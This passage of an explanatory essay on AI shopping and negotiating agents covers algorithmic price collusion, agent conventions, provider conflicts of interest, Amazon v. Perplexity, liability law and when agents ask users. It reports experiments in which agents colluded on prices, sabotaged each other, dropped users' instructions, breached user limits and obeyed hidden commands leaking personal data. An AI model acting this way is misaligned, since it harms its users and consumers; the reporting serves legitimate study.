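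Programs can learn this kind of restraint by trial and error. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated sellers that used a simple method called Q-learning, and the sellers consistently learned to charge supracompetitive prices without communicating. A Q-learning program keeps a table. For every situation and every price it could charge, the table holds an estimate of the profit that will follow from then on. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tries another at random, which is called exploration. After each round, it adjusts the estimate for the price it charged:

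new estimate = (1 − *a*) × old estimate + *a* × (profit this round + *d* × best estimate for the next round)

Here *a* is the learning rate, which sets how much one round counts, and *d* is the discount factor.

In the lamp example, let *a* be 0.1 and *d* be 0.95. Charging $18 forever is then worth $400/(1 − 0.95), or $8,000. Suppose the program starts with an estimate of $9,000 for cutting its price, because its rival didn't respond to cuts at first. Now each cut earns $700 and leads to a price war, where the best it can expect is $50 + 0.95 × $8,000 = $7,650. So a cut is actually worth $700 + 0.95 × $7,650 = $7,967.50. The first cut lowers the estimate from $9,000 to $8,896.75. After 33 cuts, the estimate drops below $8,000 and the program normally charges $18.

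Calvano and colleagues found this pattern of punishment in their simulations. After one program cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

Others think the programs may not have learned enough. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, who suggested in 2023 that high prices can result from too little exploration. If a program's first few price cuts happen to turn out badly, it will rarely try another, so it may never learn that it could have won customers without its rival matching the cut. Two such programs can keep charging $18 because neither has tested lower prices enough. Making them explore more moved prices towards the competitive level. Similarly, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that random noise in a simulated financial market could lead programs to avoid aggressive trading permanently.

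Customers pay the same whether ignorance or the threat of a price war keeps prices high. But better programs should compete harder if the cause is ignorance, and collude more effectively if it is the threat of a price war.

Experiments with language models support the second forecast, because these models can predict a price war without going through one. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that sellers' agents built on language models also reached prices above the competitive level. According to Baronchelli's *Who governs the swarm?* (2026), small changes to harmless-looking instructions affected how far prices rose. A shop could therefore raise its prices through its instructions without meaning to.

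Anthropic ran a similar game with three to eight agents, each with the same costs and trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without any channel, they read the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices don't prove it, because shops that compete fiercely also end up with the same price.

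The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose at stations that adopted it, but only if they had local competitors. In places with just two stations, margins rose only when both adopted the software. This pattern is consistent with the software weakening competition, though the researchers had to infer from prices which stations were using it. The programs also needn't have learned anything subtle, since a station has little reason to cut its price if a rival's software matches every cut within minutes.

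Removing private channels would therefore not be enough to keep prices competitive. Economists have also proposed that online marketplaces give more prominence to sellers who cut their prices, which would make price cuts more profitable.

### The textbook that cost $23.7 million

Simple rules can also push prices far beyond what any seller would want. In April 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) explains how this happened.

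Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price just below that of the other seller, bordeebook, at 0.9983 times bordeebook's price. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered, so it needed a margin.

Each full round multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so it grew by 26.8% a day and doubled in less than three days. When Eisen worked out the pattern, bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57, and eight rounds later it was asking $23,698,655.93. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that the price peaked at this level on 18 April, when profnath noticed.

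The next day, profnath cut its price to $106.23 and bordeebook followed with $134.97. If both had left their programs running, the price would have returned to its peak in 51 days.

Charging slightly less than a competitor and charging 27% more than an item costs are each ordinary business practices. The price kept rising because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1. If both sellers had undercut each other by 0.17%, the price would have fallen towards zero, halving about every 407 price changes. A maximum and a minimum price would have prevented both outcomes.

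The textbook's high price did no harm, because nobody paid it and 15 used copies were available. But people lost money in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Baronchelli recounts that a large automated sale of shares interacted with high-frequency traders' programs, and American markets plunged, then largely recovered within about half an hour. Some investors lost money because they sold at the bottom.

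### What groups do that single agents don't

A market also depends on conventions, such as what deposit is normal or how low an opening offer can be before it seems rude. In a study published in *Science Advances*, Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues tested whether language-model agents would form conventions. They paired up agents and rewarded them for choosing the same name as their partner. The agents converged on shared names without being told which to pick. Sometimes the group came to strongly prefer one name even though no agent had shown that preference by itself.

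A group of agents can develop a preference that its members don't show when tested alone, if they respond unevenly to disagreement. Suppose each agent starts by choosing at random between names A and B, but is slightly quicker to give up A when another agent chooses differently. A test of a single agent's first choice would find no preference, yet B would gradually take over.

The agents in this game had no conflict of interest, whereas a buyer and a seller both care what the normal deposit is. Still, the result suggests that a company could test its agent carefully and miss how it will behave among other agents. Baronchelli argues that this creates a political problem. Nobody authorised the terms that become standard across all the agents' bargains, even though users authorise each bargain their own agents make.

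A group of agents can also do worse than a single agent that has all the group's information. Markets are supposed to combine what different people know, and Anthropic tested a small version of this by having groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts that all four agents had favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had some facts of its own that favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. Groups of people fail in much the same way, because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

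In another experiment, Anthropic gave three agents conflicting instructions about the same piece of software without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the agents assumed the others were obstructing them deliberately and began to sabotage each other's work. Mythos 5 agents agreed to a truce in 98% of runs, while in most runs with two older models the conflict ended by force or did not end.

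Users wouldn't always want their agents to call a truce. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled their conflict with a contest, and the losers abandoned their instructions. Two shopping agents trying to book the last hotel room might do the same, leaving one user without a room.

### A separate economy for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies*, written mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind, discusses how to keep such failures from spreading. In programming, a sandbox is a closed environment where software can run without affecting anything outside it. The paper uses "sandbox economy" to mean a set of markets in which agents deal with each other.

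Such an economy can develop by accident or by design. It can also be more or less permeable, depending on how much events inside it affect the human economy. If a company's agents trade computing time among themselves for internal credits, a crash does little harm outside, but if they pay with their users' money, the users can lose their savings. The paper predicts that, unless something changes, a vast and permeable agent economy will emerge by accident.

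One proposal is to give agents their own currency and restrict its exchange for ordinary money, so that a crash among agents is less likely to spread to the wider economy. But agents have to buy things that people want, and the paper that makes this proposal acknowledges that a completely sealed economy would be useless. No single company or government controls how closely the two economies are connected. If one marketplace insists on a separate currency, users can take their agents to another that accepts dollars.

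A separate currency could also make access to shared resources fairer. The paper adapts the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's auction, in which everyone receives the same amount of currency and bids for what they want. The outcome is fair if nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own, a condition Dworkin called the envy test.

Suppose two employees, Ana and Ben, have 100 credits each, and their company offers them a beach house and a city flat for the same weekend. Both prefer the house, but Ana would pay 50 credits more for it than for the flat, while Ben would pay only 30 more. If their agents' bids lead to prices of 70 for the house and 30 for the flat, Ana takes the house and keeps 30 credits, and Ben takes the flat and keeps 70. Neither wants to swap, because the house costs 40 credits more than the flat, which is worth it to Ana but not to Ben.

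The test works only if the agents bid well. If his agent badly underestimates how much he cares about the beach, it may give up far too early, and equal budgets don't prevent that. The paper acknowledges that more capable agents may bid more cleverly and that people without agents would need some other protection. Budgets would also stop being equal if people could buy extra credits with their own money.

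To deal with crashes, the paper recommends programs that watch the market constantly and freeze a suspicious agent or transaction at once, leaving only the hardest cases to human experts. A rule that froze any price that doubled within a week would have stopped the textbook sellers after three rounds, but it would also freeze the price of a book whose author had just won a prize. Freezing a book's price would do little harm, but someone whose rent payment was frozen could lose their home. If the monitoring programs run on the same model as the agents they watch, they may also miss the same problems the agents miss.

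Speed limits are another option. The paper predicts that users will want agents that negotiate faster and faster, as happened in share trading. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that websites limit how many requests an agent can send. Some economists have proposed that stock exchanges collect orders for a moment and process them together, so that traders gain nothing by being a thousandth of a second faster. A marketplace for agents could collect offers for an hour before showing any, which would also help with agents' habit of accepting the first offer they receive.

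A speed limit wouldn't have stopped the textbook's price from climbing, though, because it rose only once a day. It wouldn't stop collusion either, since the two lamp shops can deter each other from cutting prices even if each sets only one price a day.

*Virtual Agent Economies* recommends trying such rules in small supervised markets first, for example to manage a university's electricity or a city's delivery vehicles. These trials would reveal some problems while little is at stake, but they would reveal less about the effects of shared errors, because a few hundred agents buying coffee can't move its price even if they all make the same mistake.

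## Whose interests the agent serves and who answers for its acts

An agent may order the wrong coffee by mistake, or because a roaster pays the company that provides the agent. Besides charging the user, the provider can earn money by taking a commission on sales, selling shops a better place in the results or running a shop of its own.

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University, gives Amazon as an example. In April 2025 Amazon introduced Buy for Me, an agent that buys things from other shops' websites while the customer stays in Amazon's app. In May 2026 it made this part of Alexa for Shopping, which also draws on the customer's whole shopping history. Customers get more choice, but Amazon collects data even on what they buy from its competitors, and it doesn't tell customers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against others.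 This is evidence that Amazon has a reason to steer its customers, but it doesn't show that Amazon does so.

### How a 5% commission changes a choice

Suppose a woman asks her agent to buy a suitcase. Suitcase A is worth $130 to her and suitcase B is worth $128, and each costs $100. She would gain $30 from A and $28 from B, so a loyal agent buys A. But B's shop pays the agent's provider a 5% commission, or $5, and A's shop pays nothing. If the agent gives its provider's earnings the same weight as her gains, it scores A at 30 and B at 28 + 5 = 33, and buys B. She gains $2 less than she would have from A, and the provider earns $5.

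The agent might give the commission less weight. If *w* is the weight on each dollar of commission, the agent buys B when 28 + 5*w* is more than 30, which is true for any weight above 0.4. At a weight of 0.1, the commission could change the agent's choice only when A is better by less than 50 cents.

The loss is small for each user but can be large in total. Suppose a million people buy one of these suitcases, and the difference in value to them is spread evenly between A being worth $20 more and B being worth $20 more. If the agent gives the commission full weight, one user in eight gets the worse suitcase and loses $2.50 on average. Together, these users lose about $312,500, while the provider earns an extra $625,000. None of them is likely to notice, because each gets a decent suitcase at the expected price.

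If a provider tests two versions of its agent and keeps the one that brings in more revenue, it may end up with one that steers users toward purchases that are more profitable for the provider, even though nobody programmed it to. Charging every shop the same 5% commission doesn't remove the problem, since the provider would still earn $5 on a $100 suitcase and only $3 on a $60 one.

### Proposals for a duty of loyalty

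In *AI Loyalty* (2020), Anthony Aguirre, Gaia Dempsey and colleagues proposed that developers design AI systems to be loyal, much as they try to make them fair and private. They call a system loyal to the degree that it minimises conflicts of interest, makes them transparent and puts its user's interests first. People generally assume that their doctor or lawyer is loyal in this way, and may wrongly assume the same of an AI assistant. Aguirre and colleagues considered ways to encourage loyalty, from market pressure alone to strict regulation.

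Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to impose a fiduciary duty of loyalty, the kind a lawyer owes a client, on companies that develop and deploy agents. The companies would have to disclose commissions and similar ties, and they couldn't steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests. They could use what an agent learns only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user agreed to more. In sensitive areas such as finance, the agent would need the user's consent before it acted. The duty would cover only what the user has delegated, and it would apply first in healthcare and finance, where professionals already owe similar duties.

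Much depends on how courts interpret "materially". A court might well decide that losing $2 on a $100 suitcase is immaterial, which would let the provider keep steering users as long as it disclosed the commission. A ban on commissions would be stricter, but users would have to pay for their agents some other way. The UK banned most commissions for financial advisers at the end of 2012, and advisers charged fees instead. Regulators later worried that people with modest savings were going without advice.

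A provider that takes no commissions can still supply an agent that serves its user badly. In Liu's simulated negotiations, nobody paid the models to favour the other side, yet 48% of the agreements they reached broke at least one of three duties a human agent would owe: to respect the user's limit, to get approval where the user required it, and to keep her secrets. The share was 18% for the best of the 17 models and 96% for the worst. Removing conflicts of interest would therefore solve only part of the problem, at least with small open models like these.

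### Whether disclosure and competition are enough

A simpler remedy would be to make providers disclose their commissions, then let users choose an agent. Aguirre and colleagues themselves expect loyal products to have a competitive advantage, because people would prefer a loyal assistant.

Competition could even make commissions benefit users. In the suitcase example, steering costs the average user 31 cents and earns the provider an extra 62.5 cents per user. If competition forced providers to pass all of that extra income on through lower fees, the average user would be better off. This assumes that shops don't raise their prices to cover the commissions, though they would have reason to.

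Competition works best against faults that users can see. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports a survey, cited by the UK's digital regulators, in which 60% of consumers said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. Users would notice if an agent ordered the wrong size, but they would probably not notice if it chose the second-best suitcase. Users may also find it hard to leave. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a paper from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), warns that people may be unable to take their preferences and their agent's "memory" to another provider.

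Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it, and somewhere else to go. A user who knows about a 5% commission still can't tell whether it affected which suitcase she got, because she never saw the alternatives. In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore reported an experiment in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers disclosed this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. Software may not exaggerate more after a disclosure, but its users could still discount its advice too little.

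For cheap goods, disclosure combined with independent testing is probably enough. The case for a legal duty is stronger for mortgages and medical care, where one bad choice does far more harm and is hard to undo.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A loyal agent is of little use if shops block it. Some large retailers, including Amazon, block outside agents while offering their own. Other shops make agreements with agent providers. Business Quarter's *Meta brings agentic commerce to Britain* (2026) reports that 14 retail and travel companies, including Sainsbury's, Argos and easyJet, joined the British launch of Muse in November. Such agreements give users access but could also give a provider reason to favour its partners.

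The main legal test so far is Amazon's case against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law that forbids accessing a computer without authorisation, and a similar California law.

On 9 March 2026, the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the federal law. She issued a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity's agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site while the case continued. She also told the company to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. But the order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended it a week later (Digital Commerce 360, 2026).

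On 4 August the appeals court threw out the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on how the hacking law applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges reasoned that the user accesses Amazon, with Comet's help, and Perplexity does not. They based this on how the assistant works, which the opinion describes in a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The user tells the assistant what to find, and the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next.

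This reasoning may not protect every agent. Some agents run entirely on the provider's servers and keep working after the user closes the app, which makes it harder to argue that the user's own computer is visiting the shop. Retail Insight Network reports that the court also limited its ruling to the facts of the case and set no general rule on agents.

The appeals court left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Perplexity's agent can therefore keep shopping on Amazon for now. The decision lifted the ban but didn't settle the lawsuit, which Amazon can still pursue in the trial court in San Francisco, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. It also doesn't require Amazon to serve agents, since a shop can try to block them by technical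 means without relying on a hacking law.

### The arguments for and against blocking agents

Amazon's main argument is about security. It accuses Perplexity of covertly entering private customer accounts and ignoring repeated requests to stop, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon also says that Perplexity disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, this kind of access worries shops and banks because an agent that logs in with its user's password looks exactly like the user. The shop therefore can't tell what the user authorised and can't refuse requests that go further.

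In Liu's experiments, when the other side's message contained a hidden or disguised command, the 17 models obeyed it in 5% to 57% of cases. One agent received a fake "compliance check" and sent back its user's passport number and home address. An agent with access to an Amazon account could leak years of orders in the same way.

Perplexity replies that Amazon is protecting its advertising, because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with". Amazon earned more than $56 billion from advertising in 2024, so it would have a lot to lose if agents browsed for its customers. Atkins (2026) reports in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* that Perplexity also argued on appeal that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools. Amazon's position is awkward because its own Buy for Me shops on other companies' websites. Still, advertising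 also helps pay for the shop, so Amazon might charge customers or sellers more if agents ignored it.

The third argument is that users should be free to choose who helps them. A user could ask a friend to sit at her computer and order a suitcase, and Perplexity thinks she should be equally free to ask an AI. The appeals judges had some sympathy with this, writing that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute had also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. Amazon answers that a business may decide which intermediaries it works with. It has compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision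 not to take part.

Much of the dispute is about whether agents must identify themselves. Shops can easily block agents that do, but without identification they can't distinguish a helpful agent from a thief with a stolen password. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose credentials that would show a shop who the user is, which company runs the agent and what the user has authorised. The user could cancel them at any time. A shop that received these credentials and still admitted only its own agent would find it much harder to justify the ban on security grounds. The credentials wouldn't settle whether a shop may ban other agents for commercial reasons.

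### Contracts that no human reviewed

The appeals court treated Comet's assistant as its user's tool, and the law generally treats software that makes deals the same way. Under the common law of agency, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person. According to the American Law Institute's standard summary of that law, published in 2006, a computer program can be neither agent nor principal and is an instrument of whoever uses it.

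This means that an AI agent owes its user none of the duties a human agent would. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that American courts are unlikely to impose those duties on the provider, because the user doesn't directly control the provider's actions. They therefore think new laws are needed. However, in 2024 a federal judge in California let a jobseeker pursue a claim that the software company Workday had acted as an agent of the employers whose applicants it screened. The claim was made under anti-discrimination laws, and the judge didn't decide whether Workday was liable.

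Software can form contracts under statutes written for much simpler programs. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, lets the "electronic agents" of two parties make a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. Every US state except New York has adopted the act. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also prevents courts from rejecting a contract merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

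That condition is easy to apply to a program that reorders paper when stocks fall below ten boxes, but harder to apply when an agent does something its user never expected. Suppose a woman tells a human helper to spend no more than $100 on a bicycle, and he agrees to pay $300. She generally doesn't have to pay unless she led the seller to believe he had the authority to agree to that price, and the seller may be able to claim against the helper. If a program exceeds her limit instead, the seller can't claim against the program and has seen only an order from her account. Courts would probably hold her to the deal in most cases.

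She might escape if the seller knew that something was wrong. In the best-known case on this, *Quoine v. B2C2*, a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange in April 2017 left its customers' programs without normal prices, and B2C2's program sold ether at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. A contract can fail if one side knew that the other was making a mistake, but programs don't know anything in the legal sense, so in 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the program. He hadn't expected anyone to trade by mistake at such prices, so the contracts stood.

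This test suits a program whose author chose its prices in advance. The developer of a language model never thinks about the particular goods being sold, so a court would have to look at someone else's knowledge or use a different test. The United Nations' commission on trade law offered one as an optional rule in its 2024 model law on automated contracting. Under this rule, a party dealing with an automated system can't rely on its action if the system's user couldn't reasonably have expected the action and the party knew, or should have known, this. The rule applies only in countries that adopt it.

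### Who pays for the wrong printer cartridge

Suppose a man asks his agent to buy printer toner for under $80. The agent misreads the model number and spends $70 on a cartridge that doesn't fit his printer. The shop described the cartridge correctly and doesn't accept returns.

In the United States, the man would probably bear the loss. His agent formed a valid contract, and American buyers have no general right to return things they bought online. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets an individual undo certain errors he makes when dealing with a seller's program, if the program gave him no chance to correct them. But here his agent made the error, and the shop's checkout page presumably showed the order before the agent confirmed it.

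He would be much better off in the UK or the European Union. Buyers there can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so he would lose at most the return postage, and nobody would have to work out whose fault it was. But if an agent books a hotel for the wrong night, the user generally can't use this right to cancel.

The shop would have to pay if it had caused the error, for example by listing the cartridge as suitable for the man's printer. It would also be liable if it had hidden a command on its page for agents to buy the cartridge, though the man would first have to discover this. A shop that only filled a normal-looking order would have done nothing wrong.

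He may find it hard to recover his $70 from the provider, even though it made the mistake, or at least built the software that did. Providers usually limit their liability in their terms, and American courts are reluctant to award damages for carelessness that costs someone money but doesn't injure him or damage his property. He would have a better claim if the provider had promised that the agent would ask before every purchase and it hadn't, but few people would go to court over $70.

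He could also ask his bank for a chargeback, which reverses the payment. If the bank agrees, the shop loses the money unless it successfully contests the claim. Visa has long sorted disputes into fraud, authorisation errors, processing errors and consumer complaints, such as goods that never arrived or weren't as described. His cartridge arrived and matched its description. He also can't easily call the payment fraudulent, because he gave the agent his card to buy toner. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but use isn't unauthorised if whoever used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority.

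In 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced systems that give an agent its own payment credential, tied to limits the user has set. Together with signed records like those in Google's protocol, these can show whether an agent exceeded its limits. They help less in the cartridge case, where the agent stayed under $80 but bought the wrong thing. If banks still sided with customers in such cases, shops would pay for the agent providers' mistakes and have another reason to block outside agents.

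The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should generally place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose agents get 1% of purchases wrong and each error costs $70, which averages 70 cents per purchase. If a better check of model numbers would cost the provider 20 cents per purchase and prevent half the errors, it would save 35 cents, so the provider should add it. A provider that pays for the errors will add the check, but one that leaves them to its users has less reason to, because users can't see how carefully an agent checks.

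But the user is sometimes better placed than the provider to prevent a loss, for example if the man typed the wrong model number. And if providers paid for every bad purchase, users would have less reason to give careful instructions.

### The airline chatbot that promised a refund

The man with the cartridge would have a stronger case if the shop's own chatbot had told him it fitted. A British Columbia tribunal decided a similar dispute, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had booked flights on the airline's website after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. Air Canada didn't give the discount after travel, as stated on another page of the website, and it refused to refund the difference.

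Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the idea remarkable. It found the airline was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and couldn't expect customers to check one page against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

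The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. But its reasoning is fairly conventional, and regulators have since adopted much the same position. The CMA's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) tells businesses that they answer for an AI agent just as they answer for an employee, even if another company built it.

Moffatt read the chatbot's answer himself and relied on it. If his agent had read it and booked without telling him, Air Canada could have argued that he never relied on the answer. A court could reject that argument by treating the agent as his tool, since a person who relies on what his tool reports is still relying on the airline's statement. The case would be harder if the agent had read both pages and should have noticed the contradiction.

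### The rules in December 2026

No major jurisdiction has a complete set of rules for consumers' agents, so regulators mostly apply older laws. In the UK, the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. Its March guidance mainly concerns agents that businesses use with their customers. A company whose agent recommends deals must disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. A hidden commission like the one on suitcase B could therefore be unlawful.

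When Meta's AI agent Muse launched in the UK on 24 November, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) said it expects companies that supply agents to consumers to explain the agents' risks and limitations, make them easy to control, and avoid surprising terms about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta had already made its terms fairer after talks with the authority, which is still reviewing how Muse works in practice. Meta also agreed to voluntary monitoring by the Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, according to Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). The regulator plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027 (Malcolm, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, 2026).

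Which financial rules apply to an agent depends on what it does. An agent that helps a person understand their household spending may need no authorisation, but if an update lets it recommend loans, its provider may become a credit broker and need permission from the Financial Conduct Authority.

Some people doubt that British law helps users much in practice. In *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, an article for the consumer organisation Which?, Downes says it is unclear who is responsible if an agent sends someone to a fraudulent shop. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, and the law firm AWO examined four realistic cases of harm by AI assistants and struggled to find any effective way to get compensation. The CMA's powers may deter companies, but a user who has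 lost $70 still needs a cheap way to get it back.

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on systems intended for listed high-risk uses, which don't include ordinary shopping. Since August 2026, it has also required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. The Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from favouring their own products in rankings, which could limit some kinds of steering. Since June 2026, online sellers have had to offer a cancellation button that is easy to find, and agents could presumably use it too.

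The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A company can be liable if its defective software injures someone, damages property or destroys personal data, even if the company wasn't careless. The directive could cover the loss of family photos that an agent deleted, but it doesn't cover money an agent wasted on a toner cartridge. The European Commission proposed another directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

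The United States has no general federal law on AI agents. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner circulated a draft called the AI AGENT Act, which would require providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission and bar them from benefiting themselves at their users' expense. It was still a discussion draft in August, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues. The commission can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, and it could try to treat hidden steering as unfair. But its AI cases of 2024 concerned companies that exaggerated what their products could do, such as DoNotPay with its "AI lawyer".

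State laws mostly cover narrower matters. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before the original took effect. California has barred the argument that the tribunal rejected in Moffatt's case. Since 1 January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself in court there by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A provider can still argue that its agent didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it or that the user was partly to blame. The man with the cartridge would also still have to show that the provider owed him a legal duty.

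## When the agent should ask and when people check

The man with the wrong toner cartridge probably wouldn't have needed the law if his agent had shown him the order before it paid. But an agent that showed him every order would save him little time, and he might still miss a wrong digit in a model number.

### Forms of checking

A user can insist on approving each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval before every command and file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Users can also require approval only for certain types of action. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of someone who always lets the agent read her calendar but wants to approve each invitation it sends.

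Alternatively, the user can approve a plan. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent sets out what it intends to do before it starts. The user can edit the plan before approving it once, and can still step in while the agent works. Anthropic reasons that people tune out repeated prompts and mostly want a say in the overall strategy. The Lisbon traveller, for instance, would approve "flights with one stop and four nights in a central hotel for $1,460" rather than a dozen separate searches and forms. But a plan can't cover what the agent hasn't found out yet. If the hotel sells out while the traveller is reading the plan, the agent has to pick another or ask again.

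A spending limit needs no attention from the user until the agent reaches it. It caps the cost of a mistake but doesn't make mistakes less likely. The man's $80 limit didn't stop the agent from buying the useless toner, because the toner cost less than that. A limit on each purchase also doesn't cap total spending, since an agent that may spend $100 at a time can make ten purchases of $90.

A person can review an agent's work after it is done by looking at a receipt or a list of changes. This is useful mainly if she can still undo a mistake. She may be able to cancel or return an order, but she can't take back an email that the recipient has read. An agent can keep a hotel booking reversible by choosing a refundable room, even if it costs slightly more.

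In its standard setting in 2025, OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, could edit files and run commands inside the user's project folder without asking, but needed approval to work outside the folder or use the internet. Users get far fewer requests this way than if they had to approve each action, though the agent can still ruin the files in the folder. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, however capable it is, and these two products are reasonable examples.

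Both companies also try to teach their models when to ask. Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a post on the AI blog thezvi, OpenAI's rules for its models, the Model Spec, require them to check when a person might not endorse her own request on reflection. The latest revision also lets users override the rule that a model should control and communicate its side effects.

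### A rule for asking

Whether a question is worthwhile depends on four things. Let *q* be the chance that the agent's choice is wrong, *d* the chance that the person catches the error if the agent asks, *L* the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* the cost of the interruption. The agent should ask if

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the agent is about to order a $40 cartridge that the man can't return, and there is a 5% chance that it won't fit. Asking him takes a minute of his time, which costs $0.50 at $30 an hour. If he compares the model number with his printer and catches 80% of errors, asking saves him 0.05 × 0.8 × $40 = $1.60 on average, so the agent should ask. If he only glances at the screen and catches 20%, asking saves $0.40, less than the interruption costs. Asking breaks even when he catches 25% of errors (*d* = 25%).

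A right to undo reduces *L*. If he could return the cartridge for $6 in postage, asking would save only $0.30 on average, even if he caught every error. A large possible loss can make asking worthwhile when it is unlikely to help. For a non-refundable $2,000 holiday, with a 1% chance of error and a *d* of only 20%, asking still saves $4 on average.

The rule doesn't account for people also rejecting good choices. Suppose the man wrongly turns down 5% of the cartridges that would have fitted, and finding another costs him $10 worth of time. That adds 0.95 × 0.05 × $10, or about $0.48, to the cost of asking. The question is still worth asking when *d* is 80%, but not when it is 40%, although it would be under the simpler rule.

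The agent must also have a good estimate of *q*, and an agent that misreads a model number may still be confident that it is right. If it thinks the chance of error is 1% when it is really 5%, it will expect a question to save only $0.32, so it will place the order without asking. For large sums, a fixed rule is therefore safer than the agent's own judgement. Anthropic's example is an instruction to flag any expense over $100.

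### Why people stop reading prompts

The rule treats each question separately, but frequent questions lower *d* for all of them. Suppose an agent places 100 orders a month for a small office. Ten have a 5% chance of error, the other 90 have a 0.1% chance, and each error costs $40. If the agent asks only about the ten risky orders and the manager catches 80% of errors, she avoids $16 in losses for $5 worth of interruptions. If it asks about all 100 and the extra questions reduce her catch rate to 20%, she avoids only $4.72 in losses for $50 worth of interruptions.

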